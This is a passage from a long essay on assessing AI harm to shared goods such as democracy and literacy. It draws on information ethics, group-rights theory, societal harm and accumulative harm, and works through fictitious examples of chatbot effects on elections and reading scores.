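Information ethics seems to forbid the deletion because deleting the stories causes entropy, but the pollution they cause is also entropy, which the third principle says to remove. Capurro raised a similar problem about spam and computer viruses, which people delete every day with a clear conscience. Floridi distinguishes objects from messages, his term for the actions that pass between them. A message can deserve moral disrespect if it damages what it reaches, but an object never can in itself. So the stories keep their small worth, but people ought to stop them from being sent to voters. By 2009 Floridi was also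 writing that destroying things may sometimes be welcome.

The theory therefore permits the deletion. It also suggests keeping one sealed copy while stopping the stories from spreading, because the last copy of anything has a worth that a duplicate lacks. A historian or a prosecutor might find that copy useful. Capurro doubts that the line between objects and messages is clear enough to use, and this case partly supports him. A story on a server is an object, but the same text becomes part of a message when a voter opens it, so the host has to decide about both at once.

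Either way, the case depends on how many people would read the stories and whether they would miss the vote. An assessor who had never heard of information ethics would ask the same questions and could reach the same decision, including the sealed copy.

### Whether the theory can rank receivers

An assessor with a long list of receivers needs to know which matter most. Information ethics comes closest to a ranking in Floridi's 2009 reply to a critic who had asked how to measure moral worth. Floridi answers that the more something contributes to the welfare of the infosphere, the more respect it deserves. He adds that judging what is better or worse requires practical wisdom and should not be reduced to a calculation.

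Practical wisdom is reasonable to ask for, but two sensible assessors could apply this standard to the homework chatbot and disagree about whether literacy or the reliability of grades comes first. The theory would not show that either is mistaken. The theory has a similar difficulty with democracy. If forms of government have a good of their own, so do dictatorships, and both have some worth simply because they exist. To prefer democracy, an assessor has to explain what it does for the people who live in it or show that it contributes more to the infosphere, and nobody has a way to measure that contribution.

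Doyle finds the practical implications of information ethics mostly unclear, and for ranking that seems right. Floridi's defence is that general principles help with practical problems, as they do in environmental ethics, even when they don't settle them. They help here in one respect, because someone who presumes that a reference work or a study group may matter will look for effects on it before dismissing it.

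### Sacrificing individuals to the whole

Floridi models his theory partly on the land ethic of the American conservationist Aldo Leopold, who judged actions by their effect on the whole community of soils, waters, plants and animals. Critics have long objected that this kind of ethic could sacrifice individuals for the good of the whole. If it is right to cull deer to save a forest, and people damage forests far more than deer do, the same reasoning seems to justify culling people. In the 1980s the philosopher Tom Regan, a defender of animal rights, called this kind of view "environmental fascism".

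Parts of information ethics invite the same objection. If things are ranked by what they contribute to the infosphere, a person who contributes little seems to rank low. Floridi also says that people inevitably do some evil, and that a good life is one in which they outweigh it with more good. A company could use that reasoning to argue that its product's benefit to public knowledge outweighs the harm it does to a few children.

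His earlier paper includes a safeguard by calling for absolute respect for human dignity and only overridable respect for something like a customer profile. But it ranks people this highly because they can look after the infosphere, and Mary cannot. Absolute respect for each person is hard to reconcile with a ranking by contribution. The objection therefore applies to the ranking, and Floridi can avoid it only by letting dignity limit what the ranking may justify.

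If a platform protects an election by closing 5,000 accounts, 300 of which belong to people who had done nothing wrong, an assessor who enters only "democracy: improved" overlooks those 300 people. The assessment should record the harm to them in a separate row, and the gain to democracy should not cancel it. Assessors who reject information ethics still need this rule, because a large benefit to many people can hide a serious harm to a few just as easily.

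### What an assessor can keep without the theory

The case for giving democracy or literacy moral worth apart from their value to anyone is weak. The argument's third step relies on a presumption that only someone already sympathetic is likely to accept, and Himma, Brey and Doyle each explain more simply why such things matter. Much of the practical advice holds even if democracy and literacy have no such worth.

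Himma shows another way to justify the four principles. People value information, both for its uses and for its own sake, so there is good reason to protect the records and databases through which they get it. This protection can still be strong, since most people accept strong duties to respect property even though they think it is valuable only for what it lets its owners do. Brey's alternative is similar but covers more, since he counts symbolic and emotional value as well as usefulness, and value to humanity as a whole as well as to particular people.

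An assessor who follows them can leave every informational receiver in the table and add a column for who would lose if that receiver got worse. For the homework room, the entry would name the younger pupils who need help and the older ones who learn by teaching. For a public reference page, it would include readers not yet born. "Society at large" can stand as a provisional entry, since whether a society can lose something that none of its members loses is a separate question. If the column is empty for a receiver, its place in the table depends on information ethics alone, and that receiver should not decide a verdict.

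The difference between a last copy and a duplicate is also worth keeping, because people cannot recover what no longer exists anywhere. The presumption is worth keeping too, if it is reduced to a rule that assessors check whether something matters to anyone before leaving it out. Following that rule takes an assessor perhaps an hour and requires no view about the nature of reality.

Floridi might not object to this use of his work. In a note to his paper, he says his arguments are for philosophically minded readers, and that reasons centred on human interests would more easily convince a reluctant policy-maker.

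## Deciding whether the harm is to a group, to society or only to people

An assessor who sets information ethics aside still has to say who is harmed when an informational receiver gets worse. For some entries the provisional answer was "society at large". Whether that answer holds depends on what kinds of things can have interests. On one view only individuals can, so "harm to democracy" is shorthand for harm to people. Some philosophers also give organised groups a limited moral standing of their own. Others, including the legal scholar Nathalie Smuha, think a society has interests beyond the sum of its members' interests.

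Feinberg's definition of harm could apply to people, groups and society alike. *Beyond the individual* (Smuha, 2021) states it as a wrongful setback to an interest, and includes setbacks that are not physical, such as the breach of a right. An assessor therefore has to show both a setback and a wrong. For example, a free spelling game might put the publisher of a dull workbook out of business. That would set back the publisher's interests, but offering children something better does not wrong the publisher.

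### Why only people might count

The case for counting only people is that groups cannot feel. If a parliament loses its powers, its members may feel humiliated and its voters may go unheard, but the parliament feels nothing. Collins writes in *Group Blameworthiness and Group Rights* that philosophers who study groups usually think a group can act and deserve blame, but has no moral rights of its own because it is not sentient. Her examples include Christian List and Philip Pettit, whose influential book *Group Agency* (2011) argues that groups really can be agents. They still hold that a thing is good only if it is good for human beings or other creatures that can feel.

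On this view, an assessor has to state who lost what. Suppose a chatbot repeats a false rumour about identity checks, and 4,000 people in one city stay at home on polling day. An individualist asks what those 4,000 lost, and then what other people lost. Neighbours with similar needs now have less influence on the council, and candidates can safely ignore their district. An entry that lists these losses is longer than "democracy: harmed" but much easier to check. The usual mistake is to count only the 4,000, although the principle covers everyone who lost something.

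### Organised groups as agents

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Group Rights* summarises List and Pettit's conditions for a group agent. The group must be able, as a group, to form beliefs and desires, act on them, and keep them reasonably consistent. Companies, churches and states can all do this.

A group can even reach a conclusion that none of its members shares. For example, a school board of three people might agree to buy a chatbot only if it is safe, accurate and affordable, while each member doubts that it meets a different one of these conditions. If the board votes on each condition separately, every condition passes by two votes to one, so the board decides to buy a chatbot that each member would have turned down.

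Knowing that a group is an agent does not settle what anyone owes it. Schwartzman and Walt (2017) argue in *Morality, Ontology, and Corporate Rights* that being an agent with intentions is neither necessary nor sufficient for moral status, and only a moral theory can decide who has it. Lovett and Riedener (2021), in *Group agents and moral status*, start from intuitions that seem to conflict. It would be absurd for the bank Goldman Sachs to demand a vote, or for Standard Oil to fight a break-up by claiming a right to life. But someone who promises the University of Oxford to set up a graduate programme and never does seems to wrong the university. Someone who had a happy childhood in an orphanage seems to owe it gratitude, and perhaps some money if its investments fail.

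Lovett and Riedener give three reasons to reject the simplest explanation, that people owe these things to the individuals involved. First, the debt to the organisation remains even if all the staff have changed since the promise was made or the child was raised there. Second, the individuals may never have acquired a claim. A carer may have done only her duty, and an official who accepted a promise for the university did not accept it for himself. Third, buying flowers for the orphanage's staff does not settle a debt to the orphanage.

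Explaining the debts by giving organisations moral status is no easier. If rational agency is enough for moral status, organisations such as Goldman Sachs should get a vote. If welfare is what matters, organisations have either all the rights a person has or none, depending on whether they have welfare. A theory could base the right to vote on welfare and use agency as the basis for the right to have promises kept. Lovett and Riedener consider this split arbitrary, because denying people the vote interferes with their agency at least as much as ingratitude does.

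Lovett and Riedener's own solution, the Group Interest View, rests on an interest that individuals have but can satisfy only in groups. People's lives go better when they willingly take part in a group that does something well, such as running a restaurant or a university. The view combines this with a theory on which a person has a claim whenever she has a legitimate interest in what someone else does and that interest is weighty enough to give the other person a duty.

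Anyone who breaks a promise to Oxford makes it harder for the university to act successfully, and so sets back the people who act through it. Those people have a claim not to be set back in this way. New staff acquire that claim when they join, and others meet it by helping the university. A banker may want her bank to have a vote, but everyone else's interest in keeping organisations out of the electorate outweighs hers. On this view, organisations have no moral status, although people should often behave as if they did.

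Collins goes further, arguing that organisations have a few rights that do not rest on anyone else's interests. She points out that an emotion combines a feeling with beliefs and preferences. When her university falls in the international rankings, she might feel humiliated only because her role and the university's outlook call for it, even though she does not personally care. She argues that the humiliation then belongs to the university, although the feeling occurs in her, and that any right against people who cause it gratuitously is also the university's. She doubts that this reasoning could support a right to vote, which is usually based on human dignity, and finds it plausible that individuals' rights will often outweigh those of organisations when they conflict.

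Collins's argument depends on a sharp division between the employee and the person. The humiliation may begin with her job, but it makes her own day worse, and it is hard to see why it should count as harm to the university instead of to her. An assessor can leave this question open without losing much. If a chatbot invents a scandal about a city library, the librarians will have a complaint whether or not the library has one too.

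### From a parliament to democracy and literacy

A parliament fits these accounts well because it has offices, rules for reaching decisions and an identity that outlasts any particular set of members. If someone uses AI to flood its consultations with letters from invented citizens, both the people trying to do its work and the real citizens who wrote in have the kind of complaint that Lovett and Riedener describe.

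Democracy fits less well, partly because the word has several meanings. *Democracy* (Beckman, 2021) distinguishes a set of political institutions, an ideal of collective self-rule, a principle of legitimacy or justice, and an egalitarian attitude. Only the institutions can be agents. Much of what people hope to protect is a practice, such as neighbours arguing about a new road and then accepting the vote. That practice has no membership list and cannot make decisions.

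Lovett and Riedener discuss a comparable case, the fans of Japanese animation. They allow that a fan might owe the fandom something like gratitude, but say nobody can make it a promise because it cannot accept one. If the fandom is an agent at all, they think it is closer to a hummingbird than to a human being. On democracy, they argue that citizens who vote, petition and protest take part in what a democratic state does, so they have an interest in its acting well. That interest belongs to the citizens, so the assessor is again considering people.

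The philosopher Peter French distinguishes organisations from aggregates, such as a crowd, the people at a bus stop or everyone on a middle income. Any rights an aggregate has are the rights of the people in it. A country's school-leavers are an aggregate, and their literacy is a fact about them, not a group that anyone could make a promise to or treat with ingratitude.

### Goods that people can only have together

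Testing readers one at a time would miss part of the value of literacy, because a woman who writes well gains little from it if nobody around her can read. The philosopher Charles Taylor argued that some goods are irreducibly social, meaning that their value cannot be explained by looking at individuals separately.

*Charles Taylor and the Possibility of Individualism about Identity* (Keba, 2010) sets out an argument that distinguishes language from goods such as clean air and national defence. Clean air and national defence reach everyone at once, but they are good only because of what they do for each person. A remark, however, has meaning only within an existing system of words and rules, and that system is more than the sum of all remarks. Taylor thinks culture supports action in the same way, so anyone who values people's ability to act should value the culture that makes it possible.

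Taylor also denies that a culture is just a means to benefits that people might have gained in another way. Rothfork, in *Charles Taylor, Philosophical Arguments (1995)*, explains this with physics, music and sport. People learn what these are worth only by spending years on them, which changes who they are. Taylor concludes that such cultures deserve support "not as contingent instruments, but for themselves".

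Deneulin and Townsend make a similar distinction in *Public goods, global public goods and the common good*, using everyday examples. Strangers who share a house to save money would do just as well living alone if they could afford it. But nobody can hold a carnival alone, and it benefits people as participants in a city's life.

The political theorist Chandran Kukathas objected that people enjoy every good individually, so a language can be good only for its speakers. Keba thinks this misses Taylor's point. Taylor agrees that goods are good for individuals and denies only that we can understand them all by studying individuals in isolation. Keba objects instead that if culture matters because action depends on it, then the natural facts on which culture depends, such as the fact that people die, should matter for the same reason. This is a difficulty for Taylor's argument that Quebec should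 have political autonomy. It is less of one for an assessor, who has a practical reason to consider culture and leave out those natural facts, since a homework chatbot can change how a country writes but can't change human mortality.

A stronger individualist reply, found in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on group rights, is that a good nobody can have alone may still benefit only individuals. The entry adapts an example from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, about a city with dangerous traffic. One pedestrian's interest in safe walkways is too small to oblige the city to build them, but the interests of all the pedestrians together may be enough. The city's duty would then rest entirely on the interests of individual pedestrians.

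On the entry's account, the pedestrians could then hold a right to the walkways jointly, although none would hold it alone. *Group rights and shared interests* disputes this kind of reasoning and argues that when shared interests do ground rights, those rights more plausibly belong to each individual. A true group right would need an interest that belongs only to the group. Taylor's examples do not establish that such interests exist, but they do affect what an assessor should measure, because testing each school-leaver's reading will not show whether people still write to one another or read the same news.

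### Individual, collective and societal harm

Smuha applies a similar idea to AI by sorting harms according to whose interest they set back. A police force might use a facial recognition system that is biased against people of colour. If the system leads to discrimination against one man, he suffers individual harm. Collective harm is the sum of the harms to all the people of colour on whom the police use the system. Smuha adds societal harm because everyone, including people the system never scans, has an interest in living in a society that treats its citizens equally.

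Her second example is political manipulation, as in the scandal over Cambridge Analytica's use of Facebook data. A campaign may build profiles of voters from their data and exploit their weaknesses. Data protection law gives people some control over their own data, but they can consent to its use, and their consent does not protect others who never agreed and must live with the election result.

In her third example, officials rely on an AI system to help decide who gets welfare benefits or who may have committed tax fraud. A claimant may lose money because the system applies a rule wrongly. If the officials don't understand the system well enough to check it, they also become less accountable for whether their decisions are lawful. This loss of accountability affects everyone under the same law, including people who never go to court.

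Most legal remedies require an individual to complain, and Smuha gives three reasons why that may not happen. The *knowledge gap problem* is that people often cannot tell that an opaque system has harmed them, and have even more trouble proving it. The *threshold problem* is that someone who knows she was harmed may think her own loss is too small to justify a challenge. The *egocentrism problem* is that she may accept the practice because she gains from it, which can also weaken others' attempts to act on her behalf.

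All of these problems could easily arise with the homework chatbot. A boy who finds the homework room closed cannot know that it emptied because other students switched to the chatbot. His parents will not go to court over an hour of lost help. The students who use the chatbot are pleased with their marks. Smuha adds that societal harm tends to appear late and to result from a practice repeated many times, which makes an early complaint even less likely.

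Her examples show that far more people have something at stake than the system ever deals with directly. They do not quite prove that society has an interest over and above those of individuals, because she describes the interest in equality as one that individuals share, and an individualist can count it person by person. The three problems remain whether or not society has a separate interest, since they concern who notices a harm and who has a reason to object.

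### Democracy in itself and for its results

Judging whether democracy has got worse requires some idea of why it is worth having. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Democracy* defines democracy as a method of making binding decisions for a group in which the participants are in some way equal at an essential stage. According to Ziliotti, many theorists agree that its results matter but disagree about whether anything else does.

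Some of the evidence that democracy produces good results is historical. After African Americans regained the right to vote in 1965, they won many more benefits from the state. The economist Amartya Sen observed that no independent democracy with a relatively free press has ever had a substantial famine. But critics since Plato have argued that most voters know too little to govern well, and there is plenty of modern evidence that many are badly informed.

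The Marquis de Condorcet supplied a mathematical argument in 1785. If 10,000 voters choose independently between two options, and each is 51 per cent likely to pick the better one, the majority will be right about 98 per cent of the time. (The encyclopedia gives 99.97 per cent, which is too high.) Critics answer that real voters influence one another. AI could make that problem worse, because if all 10,000 took their answer from the same chatbot, the majority would be no more reliable than the chatbot.

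Those who value democracy for itself often point to fairness. An earlier edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry discusses whether settling disagreements democratically is inherently fair. In a 2021 thesis, Kapelner finds that the main arguments for valuing democracy for itself appeal to equality or autonomy, and offers another argument, that democracy lets citizens act for one another's sake by making just rules together.

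This does not make democracy something that anyone can wrong, because the fairness is owed to citizens. Haksar (1998), in *Collective rights and the value of groups*, allows for this by distinguishing ends in themselves from things that are intrinsically good. He accepts that what groups do can sometimes be intrinsically good, but holds that the interests of individuals ultimately justify groups' rights.

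AI can reduce people's share in a decision without changing the result. Suppose a chatbot gives 3,000 voters the wrong polling day, and the winner is ahead by 20,000 votes. An assessor who looks only at results will find almost no harm, but 3,000 people have lost their equal say. Results can also improve while people's share in the decision shrinks. A town council might adopt an AI adviser that drafts better by-laws than the councillors ever did, and the councillors might then stop debating them. An assessment should report the two effects separately so that a gain in one does not hide a loss in the other.

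### Cases in which the choice changes the verdict

Most of the time an assessor will reach the same verdict on any of these views. The exceptions are worth working through.

A town of 6,000 people adopts an assistant that reads council papers and tells residents how each proposal would affect them. Everyone agrees to use it, saves time and gets better advice than before. Ten years later, hardly anyone can follow a budget without it, and the public meetings have stopped.

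If every resident is better off overall, a simple count of individual gains and losses shows no harm. There is no harm under the group views either, because the residents' ability to argue about a budget is not an organisation. Under Smuha's approach there is a setback, since everyone has an interest in a town that can govern itself, and one resident's consent cannot give up an interest the others share. An individualist who looks more closely will often agree, because children will grow up in a town without meetings and nobody will be able to check the assistant if its owner changes it. If those losses were absent, only someone who thinks society has an interest of its own would still call this a harm, and the assessment should then say that its verdict depends on that view.

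An institution that AI damages may have been unjust. For example, a licensing office might keep members of a religious minority from opening shops by losing their applications. A chatbot then helps thousands of them appeal, and the office collapses under the workload. An assessor who recorded this as harm to a public institution would be treating the office as valuable regardless of what it did.

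On Lovett and Riedener's view, only legitimate interests give rise to claims, so any enjoyment the officials took in running the office well is not enough for a claim. Lovett and Riedener argue this about autocratic states, saying that officials have no legitimate interest in the success of a state that denies people self-government, and that subjects whom it forces to take part gain nothing from doing so. Collins's rights against gratuitous humiliation would not protect the office either, since the appeals had a good purpose. Smuha's definition requires a setback to be wrongful, and here society's interest in equal treatment has gained.

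The collapse still harms some people, such as a baker from outside the minority who now waits a year for her permit, and her loss should have its own entry. When an office regulates a company, the company has an obvious motive to call it unjust, so the company should state its grounds and let someone else judge them.

**Most of the people harmed are not yet born.** A national archive stops training people to read old handwriting because an AI system does it faster. Historians are pleased, and the last experts work until they retire. Forty years later, historians discover that the system misread a whole class of land records, and nobody is left who can correct the errors.

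An assessment of only living people would show a benefit. Smuha's comparison with pollution includes harm to future generations, and individualists can count that harm too. The Group Interest View adds little here, because most of the people who lose their land will never have worked at the archive.

Individualists face the non-identity problem, which Derek Parfit made famous in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Large changes affect who meets whom, and therefore who is born. If particular people would never have existed without a policy, it is odd to say that the policy left them worse off. Someone who thinks societies have interests can avoid this problem, because the same society exists either way and can be compared with how it would have been. An individualist can answer that whoever is alive in forty years will have a claim to honest land records. That answer seems good enough for an archive.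 The problem is more serious for a change to a whole country's schooling that lasts for generations, and an assessor of such a change should state which answer the verdict relies on.

### A label for each entry

An assessor can record the result by labelling each entry "people", "members" or "shared", though some entries need two labels. "People" means the loss falls on individuals the assessor can describe in the entry. "Members" means it falls on people who willingly act through an organised group with legitimate aims. "Shared" means it affects an interest people have because they live in the same society, whether or not they used the system.

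| Receiver | Label | Who has the complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Literacy of school-leavers | People; shared | Those who read badly; everyone who relies on others being able to read and write |
| First-time voters' knowledge of government | People; shared | The voters; everyone who lives under the government they help to choose |
| Homework grades as evidence of ability | People | Students whose grades are honest; colleges and employers who rely on them |
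| Teachers' trust in unsupervised work | People | Honest students whom teachers doubt; the teachers |
| Homework rooms and study groups | Members; people | Pupils who run them; pupils who need the help |
| Public reference pages | Members; shared | Volunteer editors; present and future readers |
| The police tip line | Members; shared | Officers who work with it; anyone who needs the police to solve a crime |

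The "members" label is borderline for the homework room. A room with a rota and a pupil in charge is a small organisation, but a few friends around a table are more like the animation fans.

An assessor can label a harm "shared" without believing that society is a separate being with its own losses. An individualist can read the label as "nearly everyone is harmed a little". To avoid double counting, the label should cover only losses not already counted under "people" and "members". If the assessor cannot say what those losses are, the assessor should remove the label. If the whole verdict would change without it, the entry needs a note such as "harm only if society has interests of its own".

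The assessor can also use the labels to decide where to look for evidence. If the label is "people", it makes sense to ask those affected and to take complaints seriously. If it is "members", the assessor can ask the organisation, after checking whether its aims are legitimate. If it is "shared", a lack of complaints is weak evidence that there is no harm, for the reasons Smuha gives, so someone has to measure the receiver directly.

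## Estimating harm built up from many small effects

A few million wrong chatbot answers about how to register to vote might damage a democracy, and a few million ghost-written essays might lower a country's literacy, though a single one of either will not. Anyone measuring effects on these receivers therefore has to estimate the effect on a whole population from the effect of one conversation, which may be too small to notice.

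Feinberg called this accumulative harm. His main example, in *Harm to Others* (1984), was air pollution. The exhaust from one car does nothing noticeable to anyone's lungs, but the exhaust from all of a city's cars can make people ill. Feinberg thought that permitting all driving would cause the harm and banning it would be intolerable, so lawmakers have to decide how much total pollution to accept and who may produce it. In the 1990s the philosopher Andrew Kernohan extended the idea to culture. When many people express contempt for a group, each remark may do no measurable harm, but together the remarks can damage the members' sense of their own worth. Kernohan's case is closer to democracy than Feinberg's, because nobody can measure the contempt in a culture by taking a sample, as they can with air pollution.

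### Small acts with large results

Floridi (2012), in *Distributed Morality in an Information Society*, describes a related pattern he calls distributed morality, in which actions that are neutral or negligible individually combine into a good or bad result. His own examples are of good results. The Co-operative Bank in Britain offered credit cards that paid a charity 25p for every £100 a customer spent. Buying groceries with one was not especially generous, but the cards linked to Oxfam raised £3 million between 1994 and 2007.

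Floridi holds that an action stays neutral if it has no moral value to begin with, if it is too weak to cross a threshold, or if other actions cancel it out. An environment can also absorb some bad behaviour. For example, a driver can speed on a motorway and hit nobody because other drivers are careful, but he couldn't rely on that if they all drove like him. Floridi judges such actions by their effect on the receiver rather than by anyone's intentions, since some of the agents may be machines that have none. This suits an assessor, but Floridi doesn't specify how high the thresholds are, so the assessor has no figure to compare an effect with.

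He uses the word infraethics for expectations and practices, such as trust, privacy and openness, that make good behaviour easier but are not good in themselves. He compares them to pipes, which can improve the flow of water but not its quality. Even a society of fanatics could have high levels of trust. An assessor who finds that a chatbot has lowered teachers' trust in homework has not yet found a harm, because less trust may be an improvement if half the homework is dishonest.

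### Whether one contribution matters

Nefsky (2016), in *The Problem of Collective Impact*, expresses the doubt about small contributions as a question anyone might ask: "my doing this won't make a difference, so what is the point?" A company could defend itself in the same way, arguing that if no single answer does harm, there is no harm to add up.

Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, replies with the example of a butcher who orders another crate of 25 chickens whenever 25 have sold. Most purchases change nothing, but each has a 1 in 25 chance of triggering an extra order, which causes 25 more chickens to suffer on a factory farm. The expected harm of a purchase (the harm multiplied by its probability) is therefore one chicken's suffering. In general, if one act in every *T* triggers a harm of size *H*, each act has an expected harm of *H/T*.

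Kagan adds that the harm depends on the day's total, not on a shopper's place in the queue. If 67 people buy chickens, any one of them could have stayed at home and the butcher would still have ordered two crates. A shopper who knew that exactly 66 others were coming would have an expected harm of zero. So *H/T* is a forecast for people who don't know where the thresholds are. Kagan rejects the idea that it is each person's share of the total. If five people save 25 lives when four would have been enough, dividing the total would credit each of them with five lives, even though all 25 would still have been saved if any one of them had not helped.

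In elections, people often know roughly how far away the threshold is. If the margin is equally likely to fall anywhere in a range of 100,000 votes, one extra vote has about a 1 in 100,000 chance of deciding the result. In a district that the same party always wins by 30 points, the chance is close to zero, so using the average would overstate the harm.

Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, rejects expected-harm replies such as Kagan's. Nefsky, in *Climate Change and Individual Obligations*, reports one of his arguments, that if one car journey takes greenhouse gases past a tipping point, somebody else's journey would have done so a moment later. She allows an exception if emissions peaked exactly at a tipping point, because no later journey would then replace a journey not taken. An election resembles this exception because voting stops on a fixed day.

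### Cases without a sharp threshold

Nefsky's best-known objection, from a 2011 reply to Kagan, is that some harms have no threshold. Vance (2025), in *Against Sinnott-Armstrong*, quotes her description of "nontriggering" cases, in which the boundary between one outcome and the next is vague. For example, a lake may have enough fish in spring to restock itself and too few by autumn, although no single catch made the difference. Without a threshold *T*, the expected harm cannot be *H/T*.

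Kagan thinks such cases are impossible, at least when the harm lies in how something feels. He adapts an example from Parfit, in which a torture machine has 1,000 switches and each adds too little current for the victim to notice. The victim says he is in no pain with every switch off and in agony with every switch on. His answer must change somewhere in between, so at least one switch makes a difference.

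Spiekermann (2014), in *Small Impacts and Imperceptible Effects*, is not convinced. People may see that the first and last colour patches in a long row differ even if they can't tell any patch from the one next to it, and pain could work the same way. Gunnemyr (2024), in *Making a vague difference*, argues that the best theories of vagueness do imply a threshold in every case. But the threshold may be imperceptible, and if only perceptible differences matter morally, crossing it need not matter.

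*Apparent Vagueness and Graded Harms* (2013) argues more simply that only the word "healthy" is vague. Near its fuzzy boundary, every fish or few fish that people catch leave the stock slightly less able to recover, so the harm comes by degrees. This account fits literacy well. No sharp line separates a literate country from an illiterate one, but every pupil who reads slightly worse lowers the average slightly, and an assessor can add up the losses without looking for a threshold.

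Small effects on democracy add up in different ways. An election result changes only when votes cross a threshold, while voters' knowledge, like literacy, changes by degrees. The quality of public debate may be a true nontriggering case, because there may be no fact about which rumour finally made an argument over a new road useless. Even then, an assessor can count the people each rumour misled.

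Influencing an election may matter even if it does not change who wins. *Difference‐Making Under Metaphysical Indeterminacy* argues that people have some moral reason not to make a harm more secure, even when their act does not determine whether it happens. False stories that widen a corrupt candidate's lead from two points to four might be an example, since they would make it harder for his opponents to catch up.

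### One model that answers millions of people

The way an assessor counts actions determines how much of this dispute they have to settle. Spiekermann notes that a short pleasure drive may have no perceptible effect, but a driver's emissions over a year do, and that it makes sense to judge the year's emissions together. He finds the problem much harder when each person contributes only once.

A chatbot company chooses the training data, writes the instructions and releases the model, which then answers millions of people. Each answer is a small event, but releasing the model in that form is a single policy, and an assessor should judge it by its total effect.

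Nefsky defends a similar view about individuals. She imagines Ms Lavish, who drives a large car for fun most Sundays, and Ms Green, who rarely drives but sometimes goes to the woods to hike. If two of their trips produce the same emissions, the expected harm is the same, so anyone who judges trip by trip will tend to condemn both or neither. Nefsky thinks people have a duty to hold back enough of the time, and that it is usually a mistake to single out one act. By the same reasoning, a student who asks an AI for one essay the night before a funeral is in a different position from one who never writes his own.

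A model's answers should also be assessed together because they can share the same error. If a thousand teachers misremember how the upper house is elected, they will probably make different mistakes, and pupils will hear other versions, whereas a million pupils may learn the same mistake from one model. The company can also correct that mistake for everyone with one update, which nobody could do for a thousand teachers.

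All this reduces the problem of many hands but does not remove it. The political scientist Dennis Thompson gave that name to the difficulty of holding anyone responsible for what many people did together. Hundreds of staff may have shaped the model, schools decided to buy it, and several rivals may sell something similar. Each company can say that if it had withdrawn, students would have used a competitor's product.

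Vance gives an example that counts against this excuse. Four people are pushing a car off a cliff with someone trapped inside, though three would be strong enough. A passing jogger joins in for the exercise. The victim would have died anyway, but the jogger still seems to act wrongly. Vance concludes that it is wrong, other things being equal, to join a harmful group activity if the harm is severe, the person intends or foresees it, and staying out would require little sacrifice. A company will say that withdrawing a product costs a great deal, but correcting a known fault usually costs much less.

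Parfit proposed a broader principle, that people can act wrongly without harming anyone themselves if their acts belong to a set whose combined effect is harmful. Nefsky, in *Fairness, Participation and the Real Problem of Collective Harm*, objects that this does not explain which acts belong to the set, since anyone whose act makes no difference can claim that it falls outside. An assessor who reports the combined effect of several chatbots should therefore name the products and explain why they belong together.

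### A formula for the effect on a population

Companies have good figures for how much people use a product, but these don't measure harm. Nefsky (2023), in *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance*, discusses a similar distinction using Parfit's case of people who pour water into a cart for thirsty men in a desert. The amount of water in the cart is different from how much the men still suffer. For a homework chatbot, the number of essays it drafts corresponds to the water, but what matters is how well the students can write.

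A simple way to estimate the effect on a population is:

**population effect = share exposed × average effect on those exposed × share of the effect that lasts**

In a fictitious election with invented figures, ten million people vote for one of two candidates. A fifth of them use a chatbot, and a tenth of those users discuss the vote with it, which is 2% of voters, or 200,000 people. The conversations raise one candidate's share of this group's votes by 3 percentage points, or 6,000 votes. Half of that effect lasts until polling day, leaving 3,000 votes.

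0.20 × 0.10 × 3 points × 0.5 = 0.03 points

If those 3,000 people would otherwise have voted for the other candidate, the margin changes by 6,000 votes, because each switch takes a vote from one candidate and gives it to the other. The chatbot would change the winner only in a very close race. The next table varies the direction of the effect and the exposure.

| Case | Share of voters exposed | Change in vote share | Votes gained |
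|---|---|---|---|
| All the influence favours one candidate | 2% | 0.03 points | 3,000 |
| It favours her in 60% of conversations and her opponent in 40% | 2% | 0.006 points | 600 |
| It favours each candidate equally | 2% | 0 | 0 |
| 60% of voters use a chatbot, half of them discuss the vote, and all the influence favours her | 30% | 0.45 points | 45,000 |
| The same wide use, with influence divided 60 to 40 | 30% | 0.09 points | 9,000 |

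A model with the same influence in every conversation could have little effect on one election and decide the next because more people talk to it. Measured persuasion effects also vary a good deal, so an assessor should enter a range for each factor. If each of the three factors (exposure, average effect and persistence) could be half or double its estimate, the result could be anywhere from 0.004 to 0.24 points.

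Even if the third row is zero, conversations may have changed thousands of votes in each direction. If they did so with false claims, those voters have grounds for complaint whoever won.

The formula also leaves out indirect effects, such as when a persuaded voter persuades her sister, who has never used a chatbot. And the people who discuss politics with a chatbot may be unusually undecided or stubborn, so an average taken from another group may not apply to them. An assessor who has evidence about either problem should adjust the estimate, and one who doesn't should say which way the error probably runs.

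### What to compare the effect with

The same effect can count as a harm or a benefit, depending on what it is compared with. *Harm, History, and Counterfactuals* (2003) deals with a disagreement in legal theory about whether harm means being worse off than before or worse off than one would otherwise have been. The first meaning misses too much harm to literacy, because a child who never learns to read is no worse off than she was at four.

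"Otherwise" can mean several things. Suppose, again with fictitious figures, that a country's average reading score had been falling by 2 points a year and is 500 when a homework chatbot comes out. Four years later, it has fallen 12 points, to 488.

- If the earlier trend had continued, the score would have been 492, so the chatbot may account for 4 points of the fall.
- Without any AI, researchers estimate that it would have been 490, because students were also spending more time on their phones. That leaves 2 points for AI as a whole.
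- If this chatbot had not existed, most students would have used a worse rival and the score would have been 487. By that comparison the product raised literacy by 1 point.

Which number to use depends on the decision. A ministry deciding whether to allow AI homework tools at all needs the comparison with no AI, while a school choosing between two tools needs the comparison with the rival tool. People who have no better estimate of what would have happened otherwise can use the earlier trend as a rough substitute.

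Companies will tend to prefer comparing their product with a rival's, and if they all do this, each can show that its product did little harm even as literacy falls. An assessment should therefore report the combined effect of all such tools alongside the effect of the one product. The combined effect may not equal the sum of the separate effects.

### Delay and feedback

Smuha warns that societal harm tends to appear late, so the result of an assessment can depend on when it is done. A student who starts relying on a chatbot at eleven may not be surveyed for adult literacy until she is thirty. By then the company may have replaced the model twenty times, and nobody will be able to test the version she used. Assessors can partly address this by tracking early indicators, such as how long pupils will keep reading a difficult page, and by asking the company to keep old versions.

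Feedback can make the third factor in the formula larger than one. Teachers who no longer trust homework may set less of it, so students practise less, find writing harder and turn to the chatbot more often. Feedback can also shrink an effect. If schools respond by having students write essays in class, the students may end up practising more than before. An assessor cannot distinguish these cases with one measurement and needs at least three, taken far enough apart for habits to change.

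### What different studies can show

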